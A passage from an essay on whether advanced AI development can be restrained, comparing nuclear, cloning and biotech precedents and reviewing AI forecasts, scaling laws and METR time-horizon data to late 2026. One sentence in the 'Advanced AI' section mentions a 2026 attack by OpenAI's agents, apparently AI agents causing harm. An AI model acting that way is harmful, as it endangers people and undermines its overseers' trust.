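Restraint is more stable when few rivals can develop the technology. Maas's cases include the restriction of firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which lasted about 250 years, though historians dispute how strict it was. The shoguns had unified the country and kept most foreigners out, so they faced no nearby enemy with better guns. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers rushed to buy modern weapons. This fits Dafoe's account of how competition spreads technology, but it also shows how long restraint can last without competition.

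If outsiders can see the work, governments can check whether others are keeping their promises. Reactors and enrichment plants are easier to find than a few flasks in a laboratory.

AI Impacts also emphasises social norms, particularly among scientists. Its example is a form of geoengineering that involves spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The subject was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major journal broke with that norm in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Apparently, a few respected people can hold back a young field or allow it to grow.

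Regulators also have reason to be cautious because, as AI Impacts points out, people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good. The resulting limits on use can slow development too. For example, American utilities that built few reactors had little chance to learn how to build them more cheaply.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
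|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Protection by allies, for some states | Fertility treatment, donors, adoption | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Narrower AI, for some tasks |
| Advantage | Large and quick | Small and slow | Uncertain | Possibly very large and quick |
| Capable actors | Dozens of states | Many laboratories | Many states | A few leading companies |
| Visibility | High for large plants | Low | Low | High for data centres, low for their use |

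People can hold back from a technology even when some of the conditions that favor restraint are missing. Human cloning was hard to detect and many laboratories were capable of it, but weak demand and disgust made up for the lack of inspectors. Nuclear weapons offered a large advantage, but this was partly offset by their visibility and by the protection that allies provided.

### Does restraint work only when little is at stake?

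Barnett and colleagues could accept all this and reply that people give up only technologies that don't matter much. AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples. One is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month, and that not using them lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion in value and 100,000 to a million lives. Another is geoengineering, which it estimates could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

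Society had a great deal at stake in these cases, even if the estimates are rough. But a vaccine company would have kept only a small part of the benefit and would have risked its reputation if a volunteer had died. AI Impacts admits that this is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Barnett and colleagues wrote about advantages to those who adopt a technology, so neither example refutes them. AI offers its developers much more direct rewards, which is why Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

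Nuclear weapons are a much harder case for Barnett and colleagues, who call them the true test of whether humanity can control technology. Kennedy and his advisers considered the bomb a decisive weapon before anyone knew how many countries would build it, so people did not judge its importance afterwards by how far it spread. Most governments that considered building it decided not to. Some had American protection, a substitute that came from diplomacy rather than another technology. Others, such as Sweden, belonged to no alliance.

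However, nobody stopped the first bomb from being built. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, but a team in Paris published anyway. American journals later stopped printing such work, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had disappeared and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. The history of nuclear weapons therefore contradicts the claim that everyone who can build a powerful technology will, but not the weaker claim that someone will.

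Scientists have sometimes paused research before anyone built a technology they feared. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked researchers to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference, then resumed the work. The pause is a better precedent for a temporary halt than for a permanent ban, because it was short, the field was small, and public funders could enforce the rules that followed.

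### Advanced AI

AI depends on hardware that governments can control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, using machines that only ASML can supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. In these respects AI resembles nuclear weapons more than biological weapons. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI continues to need large sites and equipment that governments can track.

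Regulators soon notice a company building a nuclear power station, but it is much harder to tell what a data centre is doing. One that trains a dangerous model may look the same as one that updates a search engine. Inspectors would need access to records or to the chips themselves, which companies and governments would be reluctant to give.

Better methods could also reduce the hardware needed. Suppose that training a certain system takes 100,000 chips today, and that researchers cut that number by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 410 chips, which a modest company could buy and put in an ordinary building. A limit based on size would then have to fall every year, affecting more harmless users as it fell.

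Commercial incentives work against restraint more for AI than they did for the bomb. Maas found that people gave up technologies more readily when development was long, the result was uncertain and nothing could be sold along the way. An AI company can sell each model and spend the money on the next. Maas also found that restraint was easier when a single institution owned the work, but several companies and at least two governments are competing over AI. In 2022, he thought AI lacked the public aversion that had helped to stop other technologies. The 2026 surveys suggest this has changed, at least in the United States.

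A taboo among researchers would be hard to establish now, because so many have built their careers on AI. Accidents might have more influence. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials withheld treatment from hundreds of black men with syphilis. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents has already changed Amodei's policy, though it did no comparable harm.

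Advanced AI might also leave less room for failure. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, but AI Impacts points out that a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, governments could limit AI to a few countries, as they have with nuclear weapons, and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

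## How predictions about AI itself have fared

The first AI forecasters were too optimistic, as were the officials who expected a thousand American reactors by 2000. Since about 2020, most AI forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would progress.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI hasn't arrived, so forecasters have no track record of predicting it. They cite an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions. But some forecasters named a particular ability and a date, and anyone can check those forecasts.

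### Early forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known failed forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the usual date, 1965, while Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The forecast was wrong on either date. But Simon was describing what machines would be able to do, and in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage, such as handling things in rough surroundings and dealing with others face to face. Unlike Barnett and colleagues, he didn't infer that a machine able to do a job would take it.

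Simon had set shorter deadlines in a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist (2020) remarks on how much change these well-informed men expected within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion and proving an important new mathematical theorem. Both took about thirty years longer than they predicted. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996.

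Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also doubts a famous 1970 quotation from *Life* magazine, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted such a machine in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains other obvious errors. People who collect failed forecasts tend to pick the boldest ones, and some of those are not genuine.

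The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in 1965. Muehlhauser finds his criticism of the methods of the time largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that digital computers could not do something when he meant that computers programmed in the style of the 1960s could not. He also observed that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program beat him at chess.

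In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s. Most of the excitement was about expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. When the project ended in 1992, its engineers had built working parallel computers, but few companies wanted them because ordinary machines had become so fast and cheap. People in all three countries had thought they were in a race to build intelligent computers, but none of the countries succeeded.

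Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but five years later it had only about 2,500 cars. A chatbot can be useful if it is right nine times in ten, but a car has to be right almost every time, so engineers could solve most of the problem and still be years from a product.

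### Forecasts from the price of computing

The roboticist Hans Moravec focused more on when computers would match the brain than on what AI programs could do. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's power at about 10 trillion calculations a second and extrapolated the trend in computing prices. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers passed that level in the early 2000s, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could do about 11 trillion simple calculations a second.

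Moravec was right about the hardware, and if anything too cautious. He had identified the right trend but did not fully explain how it would lead to intelligence. It is much less clear whether he was right about the brain, because estimates of its computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Programs that could hold a conversation and write code appeared within a few years of his hardware milestone, but companies trained them with vastly more computing power than a single graphics card provides.

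In 1999, Ray Kurzweil used similar trends to predict that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires much longer interviews, so it is still open, but Kurzweil now looks likely to win. He was wrong, however, to expect that people would dictate most of their text to computers by 2009.

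Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. Most researchers at the time would have thought this wildly optimistic. It no longer seems so, but because he gave even odds for 2028, neither outcome by then will show whether his forecast was right.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
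| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Fifth Generation project, 1981: intelligent computers | About 1991 | Parallel computers that few companies wanted |
| Moravec, 1988: a $1,000 computer matches his estimate of the brain | 2030 | Happened by about 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in short tests; his bet is open |
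| Legg, 2011: an even chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020 |

Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual predictions, and with so many dates some were bound to look good in hindsight. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, because they gave cheaper computing as their reason and it turned out to matter a great deal.

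### Scaling laws

Before 2020, an investor had little more than comparisons with the brain to suggest what extra computing power would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, offered something much firmer. They trained language models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to predict the next piece of text. They then measured each model's prediction error, which researchers call its loss. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of data held it back, the error followed a simple formula:

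*L* = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.05</sup>

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the computing used in training, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11 per cent, since 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is 0.89. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computing (2<sup>20</sup>). These returns are poor, but they were dependable over an enormous range. A company could train some small models cheaply, extend the trend, and estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

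"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a 2020 paper from OpenAI, gave a formula for how a language model's error falls as the model, its training data and its computing grow. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. For GPT-4, it predicted the final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2020 paper, later co-founded Anthropic. Some of the people who now describe powerful AI as bound to come therefore helped to measure the trend and then raised the money to extend it. Like Moore's law, the formula gave companies a prediction on which to base their investments.

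Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their formula, and they admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust it. They knew the trend had to level off, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers should use smaller models and more data than Kaplan's team had recommended. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as descriptions of particular ranges of data, not universal theorems.

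The formula also predicted only a model's error in guessing the next word. Companies knew that spending more would reduce this error, but they couldn't tell from an 11 per cent improvement whether the model would be able to do algebra. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in ability.

### Progress that outran the forecasts

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting AI's best scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022 and about 52 per cent by 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google researchers announced a score of 50.3 per cent, almost the level forecast for 2025.

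On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57 per cent and the best model scored about 68. The forecasters had considered both this result and the previous one very unlikely. Their predictions were more accurate on the other two tests. Models improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

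The contest's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which explains part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid another group, whose software had no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt had found the contest's mathematics predictions surprisingly bold, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because models were nowhere near solving it.

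AI researchers' forecasts have changed quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date that researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart. In the later survey, the date for full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, because machines that outperform people at every task could already do every job better. Some of the gap comes from how the survey worded its questions, but it also shows that forecasts of AI capability leave much uncertain about jobs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the median forecast for a first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from 2062 to 2032 between 2020 and April 2026.

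Forecasters have sometimes expected too much even in these years. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant models completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Progress was faster than before but fell well short of that.

### Capabilities in late 2026

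The eight-hour figure is one of METR's time horizons. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's graph of these horizons the most famous chart in AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do software tasks and fits a curve of a model's success rate against the time the professionals took. The model's horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time.

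The best horizon was about 1 hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, put it at up to 27 hours by November 2026. A rise to 27 hours is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

METR estimates faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would have grown 47-fold in 20 months, rather than 27-fold. The estimates differ because the 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks than the 1-hour figure. Models had nearly outgrown the older set, on which METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If models had improved at METR's rate throughout, the best model in March 2025 would have had a horizon of only about 35 minutes on the newer tasks.

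METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

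METR's researchers have also had trouble predicting their own chart. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. After a model reached about 12 hours in February, she called that guess much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours is far closer to her first guess, although she was thinking of the older kind of task.

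The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, also shows rapid progress. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Mathematics has changed most. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an important problem about waves, and in November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from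 1992 to 2025. In 2021, Steinhardt's forecasters had expected models to solve only about half of a set of competition problems by 2025.

Models are weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up when companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is hard to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

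*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further, comparing the horizons at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam's estimates, derived from METR's chart, were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own staff's work and 41 times as long as the one Google found in its staff's work. The comparison is rough, because he had to convert scores from another index into METR's units, and because real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as described. Still, an error in the conversion would have to be very large to account for the gap. Requiring higher reliability could shorten horizons sharply. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50 per cent chance of finishing a 27-hour task would imply a 99 per cent chance only for tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

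That gap weakens predictions of full automation that rest on METR's chart alone. It doesn't show that automation is far away, because a model can be unreliable at most office work and still improve very fast, as the Remote Labor Index suggests.

### What a correct forecast proves

The recent record strongly supports the claim that very capable AI is possible, and it discredits people who were confident that machines would never do some intellectual task. Anyone who makes such a claim today needs an argument that would not also have ruled out a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis. The record also gives reason to take short timelines seriously, though forecasters who extrapolate from a trend can still overshoot, as Cotra's second guess probably did.

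However, none of these forecasts tested whether people could stop AI. The computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. At one doubling every six months, it grew about 270 million times. If chips had doubled in performance every two years, better chips would explain a factor of 128. The remaining factor of about two million had to come from specialised hardware, more chips and longer training runs. The doubling continued because companies kept increasing their spending on these.

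Air travel shows how a dependable trend can break. The number of airline passengers had grown almost every year for decades, and in January 2020 an airline could forecast the year's traffic with some confidence. Then governments closed borders to slow the spread of covid, many people stayed at home, and passenger numbers fell by about 60 per cent. The forecasters understood air travel, but they had made the usual assumption that governments would allow people to fly.

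A determinist can reply that the spending on AI was itself predictable. Each better model attracted customers and investors, their money paid for the next one, and no company wanted to fall behind. Someone who had read Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and who knew how much businesses pay for office work, could have guessed that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a good reply because it fits Dafoe's account of competition and explains why the trend continued through changes of leadership, lawsuits and the 2023 pause letter.

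But the reply shows only that companies will spend when they are free to and expect to profit. No government has yet limited the size of training runs, so the trend has not met a serious obstacle. Anyone who claims that advanced AI is inevitable must also predict that governments won't impose a limit, or that a limit would fail. That is a political forecast, and skill at extending computing trends doesn't qualify someone to make it. Amodei helped discover the scaling laws, yet he reversed his view of a slowdown within eight months.

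Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters say how their dates would change under different policies, because officials can learn little from a probability alone about whether a decision would alter it. Few published AI forecasts do this. As a crude example, suppose that growth in computing doubles AI's effective computing power twice a year, and better methods double it once more. A law that froze the size of training runs would leave one doubling a year, so three years of progress would take nine. It would take even longer if researchers also need large experiments to find better methods. If AI can find them without such experiments, the freeze would delay progress much less.

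The determinist can also point out that air travel recovered. By 2024 airlines were carrying more passengers than in 2019, because people still wanted to fly and the aircraft were still there. Developers who resumed work after a pause would likewise still have their chips, their methods and most of their customers. AI progress would therefore probably return to its old trend once a limit ended, which is a good reason to think about how long a limit could last. But the recovery of air travel is not evidence that AI would keep advancing at the same pace during the limit.
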